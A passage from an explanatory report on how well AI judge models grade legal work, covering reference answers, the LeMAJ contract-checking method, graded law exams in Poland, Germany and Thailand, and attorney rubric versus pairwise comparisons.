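| Qwen3-14B | 77.84% | 86.14% | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 79.30% | 4.7 | 4.4 |

With the reference answer, Qwen3-14B, which a firm can run itself, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 without it.

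Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to legal questions having more definite answers than most open questions, because they usually rest on particular statutes and precedents. One question asks for the content of Article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law. The better answer says that parents must balance children's study with rest and prevent internet addiction, while the worse one lists other parental duties in equally official language. A judge can't tell which is right unless it has learned the article or is given its text. Another question asks what an agency should do about an unpaid fine. The reference answer gives a surcharge of 3% a day, capped at the amount of the original fine, while the worse answer mentions only "a specified proportion".

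The results by level mostly fit this explanation. On knowledge questions, which often have one right answer, Qwen3-14B improved by 14 points and GPT-4o by 11. On analysis, every judge improved by less than 5 points. On writing, where many different drafts can be good, GPT-4o and Kimi got worse.

Changing the judges' procedure without giving them new information helped much less. Reasoning before the verdict changed accuracy by less than two points. When judges first wrote their own rubric, Kimi's accuracy fell by almost nine points, and the other judges' accuracy changed by little more than one point. The judges probably lacked legal information rather than a better procedure.

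Some of the gain, however, comes from the benchmark's design. Of the 296 decision pairs, 137 ask for a prison sentence, and their labels depend only on which answer is closer to the reference. A judge that can see the reference prison term can find the label by subtraction. The table therefore also gives the gains without the decision level, which are smaller but still substantial for every judge except Kimi. Even these gains are probably too high, because the annotators used the reference answers to write the rubrics, and Gemini's scoring prompt included the reference answers where available. A judge that sees the reference therefore has much of the information that produced the label. A fairer test would use labels from lawyers who looked up the law themselves.

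The benchmark also can't show whether having a reference answer makes a judge model too strict on legal questions, as it seemed to on the heart-tracing questions. This is because the judge compares two answers and has to pick one, even if both differ from the reference.

Reference answers also take expert time to write, and a new question about a client's contract won't have one. For such cases, LeMAJ has a judge check the answer against the document instead.

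## How LeMAJ checks legal answers against a document

LeMAJ grades answers to questions about contracts by comparing them with the contract. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) based the method on interviews with four lawyers about how they review other lawyers' work. One lawyer compared each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. Another listed the key elements, such as five exceptions to a rule, and checked that all were there. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, a legal AI company whose *Earning Your Confidence* describes LeMAJ as its internal evaluation app.

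### From labels to scores

The judge model receives the contract, the question and the answer. In a single prompt, it splits the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, and labels them. A point is "incorrect" if it contains a factual error or something invented. An accurate point is "correct" if it helps answer the question and "irrelevant" if it doesn't. The judge then adds any important points the answer left out and labels them "missing".

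The numbers of points with each label give the scores:

Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct / (correct + missing)

Relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One question asks for the payment terms in a services contract. The answer contains three points, and the judge adds a fourth.

| Point | Label |
| --- | --- |
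| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the statement of services | correct |
| Customers who pay by invoice have 45 days | correct |
| The order form may set different terms | irrelevant |
| Services may be suspended for late payment, unless the parties are in dispute over it | missing |

Correctness is 2/2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is 0.67. The "irrelevant" label is debatable, because a customer whose order form says 30 days would want to know that the form overrides the 45 days. If the judge had labeled that point "correct", precision would have been 1, recall 3/4 and relevance 0.86.

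The formulas count every point equally, so a wrong liability cap lowers the score no more than a wrong contract title. Each error also lowers the score less in a longer answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested a system that averaged about 18 claims per answer on European data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim. An answer with 17 correct points and one incorrect point would score 0.94 for correctness under LeMAJ, even if the error would lose the client's case.

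### Agreement with lawyers

Enguehard and colleagues tested LeMAJ on Robin AI's own contract questions and on 170 answers about contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Lawyers scored each answer's correctness and relevance on a five-point scale. The table shows how closely each grader's scores correlated with the lawyers'. The conventional judge is DeepEval, an off-the-shelf tool that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model LeMAJ used. For relevance, DeepEval also compared each part of an answer with the question.

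| Grader | Correctness, own data | Correctness, LegalBench | Relevance, own data | Relevance, LegalBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Conventional prompted judge | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Best text-similarity score, using a reference answer | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

LeMAJ did best in every column, but this doesn't show that splitting answers into points was the reason. LeMAJ's prompt defined four labels, while the conventional judge's prompt for correctness did little more than tell it to evaluate the answer's correctness. A fairer test would give both judges equally detailed instructions. A judge can also do well on whole answers, though the evidence comes from a different task. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 score whether legal answers reached the right conclusion, and its scores correlated at 0.85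 with those of two law-trained annotators.

The gap between 0.26 and 0.70 is probably due more to the answers than to the judge. Models rarely made factual errors in this task. In one set of Robin AI's answers, lawyers labeled only 24 of 2,144 points incorrect. The LegalBench answers also had too few errors, so the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers and added them to the 150 a model had produced.

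Adding errors to a data set can raise a correlation sharply without any change in the judge. Suppose a judge catches 75% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If 12% of the answers are wrong, its verdicts correlate with the true ones at 0.67. If only 2% are wrong, the correlation falls to 0.40. Errors written by hand may also be easier to spot than a model's own. The relevance scores fit this explanation. Lawyers often found answers incomplete or padded in both data sets, and LeMAJ's correlations for relevance are nearly equal.

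LeMAJ's accuracy on correctness looks much better, at 95% on Robin AI's data and 88% on LegalBench. A score counts as accurate if it matches the lawyers' score after rounding down to a quarter point. But the researchers note that more than 90% of answers are typically fully correct. A judge that gave every answer full marks would therefore have reached about 90% on Robin AI's data and, with the 20 added answers, between 79% and 88% on LegalBench.

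### Agreement between lawyers

Lawyers can also use LeMAJ's method themselves by labeling points that the software has already separated. Two lawyers agreed on the correctness score for 77% of the 150 original LegalBench answers when they used the five-point scale, and for 88% when they used LeMAJ.

Part of this gain may come from asking lawyers a narrower question. On the five-point scale, a lawyer can call an answer "mostly correct" because it seems vague or incomplete. With LeMAJ, the correctness score falls below 1 only if the lawyer labels a specific point incorrect. Narrower questions are still useful to a firm that wants consistent reviews, but the agreement figures don't correct for chance. Two lawyers who each gave full marks to a random 90% of answers would agree on at least 81% by chance.

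Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. One example shows why. Asked when a licensing contract took effect, a model replied that the contract doesn't define an effective date, that the parties entered into it on August 24, 1995, that the license term began on August 1, and that a lawyer should look at the discrepancy. LeMAJ and a lawyer both found all four points accurate. One considered all four relevant and the other only the start of the license term, which gave relevance scores of 1.0 and 0.4. Relevance here depends on what the client needs to know, so checking the answer against the contract can't resolve the disagreement.

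### A cheaper judge that misses errors

To reduce costs, Enguehard and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku, a smaller model, on lawyers' labels for Robin AI's contracts. They paired each judge's points with the lawyers' and measured how often the labels matched.

| Judge | Labels matching the lawyers' | Points labeled incorrect (lawyers: 24) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.76 | 41 |
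| Haiku, prompted | 0.45 | 0 |
| Haiku, best fine-tuned version | 0.84 | 1 |
| Haiku, fine-tuned with invented errors added | 0.81 | 23 |
| Majority vote of fine-tuned judges | 0.85 | 1 |

After fine-tuning, Haiku scored higher than the larger model, but the best single version labeled only one point as incorrect, so it missed at least 23 of the 24 errors that the lawyers found. The overall figure hardly reflects this failure because errors make up about 1% of the points, even though they matter more to a law firm than most of the others.

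With invented errors added to its training data, the judge labeled 23 points "incorrect", close to the lawyers' 24, but the totals don't show whether they were the same points. Enguehard and colleagues consider fine-tuning with added data the best compromise between cost and performance. I would want more evidence than similar totals before choosing it for a judge meant to catch errors.

The researchers examined 212 labeling errors by the prompted Sonnet judge. In 90 of them, the judge was too lenient about missing detail. Another 41 were statements that LeMAJ dropped when it split up the answer, so it never checked them.

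The researchers also propose using LeMAJ to decide which answers a lawyer needs to read. An answer skips review if its correctness is 1 and its relevance is at least 0.80, or at least 0.85 on LegalBench. The payment answer above would go to a lawyer because its relevance is 0.67, but changing the one debatable label would let it skip review.

This rule cleared 270 of 870 answers about Robin AI's contracts and would have saved about 31% of the estimated review time. The advertised saving of "up to 50%" applies only to the best contract type. On LegalBench, the rule cleared 51 of 150 answers, and lawyers rated the correctness of those 51 at 0.96 on average. Two of them could still have been completely wrong. The LegalBench trial also left out the 20 deliberately wrong answers, which would have been the best test of whether dangerous mistakes get through.

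### What a document can settle

Experts can usually agree on whether a text supports a statement. Qian and colleagues had two annotators compare 148 claims from AI-written legal answers with the passages cited for them. The annotators chose the same label, out of four, for 88.5% of the claims (kappa 0.85).

Judge models are less reliable at this. Qian and colleagues' system, GANDR, drafts an answer and then checks each claim against its cited passage. It flagged poorly supported claims with an F1 score of 0.84, but the sample contained unusually many of them. The published rates imply a share of about two thirds, so flagging every claim would have scored 0.80. They also imply that the annotators found fault with about 11 of the 35 claims that GANDR had labeled "supported", so a lawyer who skipped those 35 would have missed about 11 that needed attention.

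Checking only the cited passage also makes it hard to confirm that something is absent from a document. One answer said that an agreement doesn't address who owns intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. GANDR marked the claim unsupported, but no single clause could have proved it. LeMAJ's judge receives the whole contract, so it can check such claims and look for omissions.

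Even a well-supported answer may rest on the wrong documents. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about Canadian case law, first with cases the models had searched for and then with the cases the experts had based their answers on. A judge model measured the share of each answer's claims that the documents supported and the share that the expert's answer supported.

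| Model | Supported by documents: own search | Supported by documents: experts' cases | Supported by expert's answer: own search | Supported by expert's answer: experts' cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 77% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma | 74% | 80% | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen | 71% | 75% | 42% | 58% |

When models used the experts' cases, their answers came much closer to the experts' answers, but how well the documents supported those answers barely changed. A judge model given only the retrieved documents would therefore mostly fail to detect a poor search. An answer that differs from the expert's isn't always wrong, though, since other cases can also support a sound answer and models often added details the expert had left out.

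The judge could also be too strict. Zhao and colleagues read two samples of 25 claims that the judge had marked as unsupported, and considered about 42% of one sample and 60% of the other legitimate. Most of these claims gave context or combined several passages, and a judge that looks for a close match can easily reject such claims.

Checking an answer against a document also can't show whether the document is the right law for the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer could say yes and cite a real 30-day rule, but another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A judge model given only the 30-day provision would accept the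 answer.

The problem also occurs in commercial products. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, lists "inapplicable authority" among the causes of their errors. The term covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction or court, and decisions that a later court has overruled.

The same limitation applies to contracts. Suppose a lease allows the landlord to enter without notice, but local law requires a day's warning. LeMAJ would correctly find that the lease allows entry without notice, but a tenant who asks about their rights needs an answer based on local law.

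Taranukhin and Shwartz propose recording the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case for each question, then checking whether the cited source applies in those circumstances. They tried this on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, so the trial shows how the labels work but not how often real systems fail. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. A judge model could suggest the labels, but they want experts to confirm the labels for high-risk claims, such as claims about deadlines or immigration status.

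## The Polish appeals-board exam and other graded legal exams

Grading a law exam is harder than checking an answer against a contract, because the grader also has to decide how much each mistake matters. Exams have official criteria, a pass mark and examiners, so researchers can compare a judge model's decisions with the examiners'. In a Polish study from November 2025, a judge model gave near-full marks to three exam papers that the official examiners had failed.

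### Near-full marks for three failed papers

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, for example when a company claims that an agency wrongly rejected its bid. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam in which they have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the 2025 exam. The models could search legal commentary and earlier rulings, while human candidates relied on memory. The official committee graded the models' judgments, which the researchers had not corrected.

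GPT-4o then graded the same three judgments. Its prompt listed the committee's criteria, the maximum points for each, and 12 official answers on matters such as the deadline, the costs and the outcome. Each cell below gives the committee's points first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
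| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic and wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o and the committee gave nearly the same language scores to the two better papers. Law and facts account for about 50 points of the gap between their scores on every paper. GPT-4o's scores for the best and worst papers were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee's.

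A paper passes if it earns at least 50 points and contains no "cardinal" errors, which are serious enough to fail it on their own. The committee found such errors in all three papers. The errors included the wrong number of adjudicators, missing signatures, and citations of irrelevant or nonexistent provisions, such as an invented Article 514(4). GPT-4.1's judgment looked the most professional, but it addressed a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

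GPT-4o identified one of the central mistakes in Bielik's judgment but badly underrated its importance. In the exam case, an agency had rejected a bid although one of the bidder's documents was merely incomplete. Under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, the agency should have asked for the missing material, but Bielik's judgment relied on Article 107(3). GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and still gave the judgment 28 of 30 points for legal provisions.

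The prompt probably contributed to this. It gave a range of points for each criterion but didn't specify how many points to deduct for a given mistake, and it had no rule about cardinal errors. It also left out the exam case, so GPT-4o could not detect that Bielik and GPT-4.1 had mostly repeated provisions already cited in the case. The committee gave no points for repeating them.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because the official answers in the prompt included the exact costs and the number of adjudicators. The committee criticized all three judgments for how they handled costs and at least two for the number of adjudicators, but neither problem appears in GPT-4o's comments.

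The study is small, with three papers on one case and a single judge model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The committee knew that AI had written the papers. Its members said this didn't affect their grades, and it seems unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. A more important limitation is that GPT-4o graded no passing papers. It might have given a competent lawyer's judgment 99 points or the same 88, so the study can't show whether a higher pass mark would have made GPT-4o's grades useful.

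### What a grading scheme adds

Newer judge models can do much better. In *GradeLegal*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade students' solutions to two German law cases. For the public-law case, 16 students wrote about 1,500 words each in a timed mock exam. For the criminal-law case, 71 students wrote about 6,600 words each at home over several months. German law exams use a scale from 0 to 18 points, and 4 is a pass.

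The models graded answers using a sample solution, a grading scheme that assigns points to parts of the answer, both, or neither. The table shows their agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, first for public law and then for criminal law.

| Judge | Neither | Sample solution | Grading scheme | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.60 |
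| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 / 0.16 | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.09 |

For GPT-5 and Gemini, the grading scheme helped more than the sample solution, even though the solution was more detailed. A sample solution shows what a good answer contains, but not how many points to take off when part of it is missing. The Polish prompt similarly included the right answers but not how many points each was worth. GPT-4o did poorly in the German test even with both aids, so the Polish result may reflect that model's limits more than those of judge models in general.

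More material doesn't always help. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5, but either aid lowered its agreement, and both together lowered it most. A law school would therefore have to test its chosen judge model on its own exams.

In public law, GPT-5's 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and assistants who graded with the same scheme. With only 16 papers on one case, both figures are uncertain. The 0.60 in criminal law is harder to interpret because the solutions were longer and more varied, and the original graders hadn't used the grading scheme, which a legal expert wrote later. There is also no figure for how well those graders agreed with one another, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among them.

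Combining judges helped in this study. In criminal law, taking the lowest of three smaller open models' grades gave a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the best of the three alone. This probably worked because open models tended to grade generously. Even the median grade from three larger open models was at least two points too high on 54% of the criminal-law papers. A panel that takes the lowest grade may be a reasonable substitute for GPT-5 at a university that can't send students' work to an outside company, at least for feedback on practice exams.

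### Why a high correlation can hide wrong pass decisions

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a larger German benchmark, compared its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with three reviewers per solution. The judge received a reference solution and ten general criteria, such as legal grounding and the application of the law to the facts. The reviewers graded 45 solutions independently, without knowing who had written them. Students and other participants wrote 30 of the solutions, half of them with AI help, and models wrote the other 15.

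On the human-written solutions, the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of legal grading by BenGER's lead author, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.63 for a single reviewer's grades. Averaging three reviewers raises this to 0.84. A fourth reviewer's grades should therefore correlate at about √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73, with the average of the other three. The judge agreed with the reviewers' average about as closely as another reviewer would have.

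The correlation fell to 0.64 for solutions written by models. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each of five reviewers, they checked whether the judge's grades agreed with the other reviewers' grades about as well as that reviewer's did. The judge met this standard for three of the five on human-written solutions and for none on model-written ones. The test is hard to pass with only 15 solutions, but the result is still a concern because BenGER mainly uses the judge to grade models.

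Even a correlation well above 0.76 doesn't guarantee correct pass decisions. A constant offset in the judge's scores can cause wrong decisions without lowering the correlation, though an examiner can subtract it. Errors in both directions are harder to fix, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 4.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 | Paper 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
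| Examiner | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Judge | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The judge's average grade is exactly right, no grade is off by more than two points, and the correlation and quadratic-weighted kappa are both 0.96. Yet the judge passes both papers that should fail and fails two that should pass. The agreement figures are high because the judge easily separates the four weak papers from the two strong ones, but pass decisions depend on small differences among the weak ones.

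BenGER shows a milder version of this. The judge's and reviewers' average scores differed by only 0.01 points out of 100, but the judge's grade for a given solution was typically off by 2.7 points on the 18-point scale. The kappa between the judge and the reviewers on pass or fail was 0.60. If about 70% of solutions pass, that means they disagreed on about one in six.

GPT-5's grades in public law have the same weakness despite the kappa of 0.91. A third of them were off by at least two points, and most of those were too high. In criminal law, 58% were off by that much.

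A single human examiner can make the same kind of mistake. In BenGER, the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' grades for a solution were 5.2 points apart on average. Nagl describes an earlier German study in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams, and the average gap between the highest and lowest grade was 6.47 points. A judge that is off by 2.7 points may be no worse than one examiner, but neither is accurate enough for a student close to the pass mark. A second examiner could review all the papers near the pass mark, whether a model or a person graded them first.

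These errors matter less when researchers compare groups. BenGER's judge scored participants who used AI 15.7 points out of 100 higher than those who worked without it. Human reviewers put the gap at about 14 points on a smaller sample. The ranking of the 12 tested models also stayed almost the same when five other judges regraded their solutions.

### When the grading rules are silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where human graders disagreed because the official rules left a point open. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

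Under the regulation, a grader first decides whether the result is correct and then how good the reasoning is. A correct result earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", with other levels in between. One question depended on section 1023/1 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three of the answers reached the right result but cited only the general rule in section 1023. The regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for this omission.

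One examiner treated the omission as fatal and gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two examiners gave each answer 6 to 8 points. Of the 26 judge models, 22 gave average scores in or near the majority's range, three gave averages between the two sides, and one, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner with an average of 2.33. None consistently graded as the strict examiner did.

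The three judges that the researchers studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, all mentioned section 1023/1 in their explanations for every one of these answers, but they treated the omission as less serious than the strict examiner did.

Across all 15 answers, these three judges agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.36. On the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75, so the judges were no more consistent in general. Their overall agreement was higher because they happened to share one reading of an unclear rule.

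Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that the usual way of choosing a judge favors the majority's reading. Developers pick the judge that agrees best with a group of human graders, so they would reject one that graded like the strict examiner because it would look inaccurate. A larger panel of judges wouldn't help, since nearly all the available ones lean the same way.

Whether this harms candidates is less clear. The evidence comes from three answers and one dissenting examiner, and the majority's reading may be fairer than letting a candidate's grade depend on which examiner reads the paper. The greater risk is to the exam board. Disagreement among examiners reveals a gap in the board's regulation, which a panel of judge models that all agree would hide. The board could close the gap by stating how many points to deduct for a missing citation.

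### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

The Thai examiners disagreed about how strictly to grade the same legal argument. Grading is also difficult when a candidate's legal reasoning differs from that in the official solution. The facts of an exam case can often support more than one conclusion, and lawyers may disagree about how to read a statute.

Nagl explains that under German law, these exams affect a constitutional right to choose one's occupation because they control who can enter a profession. Examiners therefore may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons, though they can give it fewer points than a better-argued solution. They also may not count an error twice, so if a candidate makes a mistake early on and then reasons correctly from it, examiners can't penalize the resulting "follow-on errors" as new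 mistakes.

Nagl illustrates this with a question A, worth four points, whose answer decides whether question B, worth six, arises. For example, A might be whether two people made a contract, and B whether one of them broke it.

If the facts are ambiguous and a candidate argues well that there was no contract, B doesn't arise. If the total stays at ten, even a perfect answer then earns only 40%, below BenGER's pass mark of 50%. If the examiner calculates the grade from A alone, the candidate can get 100% for less work than someone who completed both steps. Neither result is fair, so the examiner needs a rule for such answers, perhaps awarding more points for the fuller argument needed to reject the contract. Some exams ask candidates to continue with B in case their answer to A is wrong, and then B counts as usual.

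Now suppose the facts clearly show a contract and the candidate wrongly denies it. The candidate loses points on A and omits B because of that mistake. The examiner can decide how heavily to penalize the wrong decision, but can't count the missing step as a separate error. If the candidate does go on to B and misstates the rules on breach, that is a new error, and the candidate loses more points for it.

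In both cases, a judge that compares the answer with one reference solution will find that B is missing. Unless it also identifies why B is missing, it may deduct six points each time. BenGER gives some reason for concern, since its judge tended to disagree with the reviewers when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference. The judge in the heart-tracing study was also too strict when correct answers differed from its reference.

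Nagl recommends giving points for arguments rather than for results alone, adding separate paths to the grading scheme for known alternative solutions, and sending unexpected solutions to the examiner. In Germany, examiners have to read every paper themselves, so a judge model could be used to suggest grades but not to select papers for them to skip.

A judge that credits alternative answers must still penalize fundamental errors, which GPT-4o excused in the Polish exam. An argument based on an invented statute is not a defensible alternative. Examiners disagree about which errors are enough on their own to fail a paper, so Nagl advises defining these errors in advance and penalizing them with either a fixed deduction or a lower final grade. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have led GPT-4o to fail the Polish papers.

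Nagl also found no study that had tested an automated grader on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. Such a test would need only a few altered papers. An examiner could take a real solution, change the answer to an early question, and rewrite the later steps to follow from it. The judge shouldn't mark the new answer wrong if it is defensible, and if it is a mistake, the score should fall only as far as the examiner's rule allows.

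## Lawyers' grades by checklist and by comparison

A lawyer can score each answer against a standard or compare two answers and pick the better one. The method affects how consistent lawyers appear to be, and therefore how well a judge model has to do to match them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys use both methods on the same tasks.

### The same tasks graded in two ways

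The 30 tasks come from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They represent work at large US law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers from prompts that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

The 51 attorneys, who had a median of 10 years' experience, alternated between the two methods. On one task they scored three answers, one from each level, against an expert-written rubric, and on the next they compared three such answers in pairs. This produced about 1,500 judgments by each method. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task to rank the three levels, and measured how well that ranking matched the intended order.

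| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Single judgments favoring the higher level (ties count half) | 67% | 54% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations overstate how much the methods differ for a single lawyer, because pooling lawyers' judgments magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If their errors are independent and each has a 67% chance of favoring the higher level, the majority will favor it about 93% of the time, compared with 64% if each has a 54% chance.

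A correlation of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean the attorneys agreed closely. Two attorneys who compared the same two levels on the same task favored the same level only 55% of the time, though they usually read different versions of the answers. A firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect reliability closer to the 67%.

In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the rubrics gave answers from two different levels the same points. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mostly checks completeness can record that two memos mention a deadline, but not that one explains the deadline's consequences better.

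GPT-5.4, used as a judge model, graded the same work. Its rankings correlated with the attorneys' at 0.38 when both made comparisons and at 0.20 when both used the rubric. The 0.20 correlation is low partly because the attorneys' rubric rankings often rested on small differences that a second group of attorneys might not have reproduced.

GPT-5.4's rubric rankings tended slightly toward the reverse of the intended order, with a correlation of −0.25. Its deductions for errors and irrelevant material explain much of this. Answers earned an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points from the lowest level to the highest, but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, so the "excellent" answers had the lowest total. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The deductions may still have been correct, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes.

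### Was the intended order right?

In these results, a method counts as successful if it recovers the order that the prompts were meant to produce. Nagl objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics capture well. In addition, nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. The low correlation may therefore reflect weak rubrics, or rubrics that measure something other than what the prompts changed.

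In partial reply, Yang and colleagues report that an attorney with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences between levels realistic. They also had GPT-5.4 grade answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. It favored the intended answer in 58% of comparisons but in only 45% of rubric gradings. No attorneys graded these mixed answers.

A more serious problem is that the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the attorneys' comparisons. A grader who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher level more often than any of the attorneys did. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% rate of choosing the higher level is therefore weak evidence that it judges legal work better than the attorneys did.

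To test the effect of length, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the "excellent" ones. When twelve attorneys repeated 300 of their comparisons with these versions, the share in which they chose the "excellent" answer fell from 70% to 44%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, they would have chosen the "excellent" answer about 57% of the time had the two been equally long.

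That figure is close to the 54% for rubrics, but the two cover different comparisons, and nobody tested how length affected the rubric scores. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a careful memo has to cover exceptions.

The most experienced attorneys agreed with the intended order least often. Those with at least 20 years in practice favored the higher level in 56% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74%. One would expect the opposite if the intended order closely matched legal quality. The senior attorneys may have been less impressed by length or may have read less carefully. JudgmentBench is good evidence that comparison is faster and picks up differences these rubrics miss, but much weaker evidence that those differences should matter to a client.

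### Rubrics that experts apply consistently

Rubrics look better in studies that measure whether two graders reach the same verdict on each criterion. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 law and finance tasks with 19,356 criteria, which carry positive or negative points as in HealthBench. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Experts who had not written the tasks approved 93.9% of the criteria.

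Researchers checked three judge models by having them and two experts grade answers to 101 tasks. The two best judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with an expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Their average kappas with the two experts were 0.605 and 0.603, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535. The comparison is fair because the researchers compared each model with one expert at a time, as they did the experts. By macro F1, the experts were slightly ahead, at 0.813 compared with 0.802 for GPT-4.1. The figures combine law and finance, so agreement on the legal tasks alone could be higher or lower.

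These results are consistent with JudgmentBench, because a rubric can be easy to apply and still be poor at ranking. If two answers meet the same 12 of 15 criteria, the graders may agree on every verdict, but the rubric won't show which answer is better.

Agreement also depends on how many verdicts a grader can choose from. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, macro F1 between people and judge models was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three possible verdicts and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Much of that rise may come from having fewer options, since random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common verdicts and 0.50 with two. Removing the middle option discards information about answers that partly meet a criterion.

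### Why a majority is easier to match than a person

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 413 questions about US law. Practicing attorneys wrote the questions, model answers and yes-or-no criteria, which took about four hours per question. To choose a judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three models make 341 criterion decisions on 45 answers. The table compares each model with the attorneys' majority. The error columns show errors as shares of all decisions.

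| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Lenient errors | Strict errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |

Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.644. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judge models exceed the human baseline. But as with JHealthBench-L, the comparison favors the models, because they only had to match a combined verdict, while the attorneys had to match individual colleagues.

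Suppose every grader, human or model, is right 85% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Two people then agree on 74.5% of decisions. The majority of three people is right about 94% of the time, so the model agrees with that majority on about 81% of decisions. The model therefore appears about six points better than the people, although it is equally accurate.

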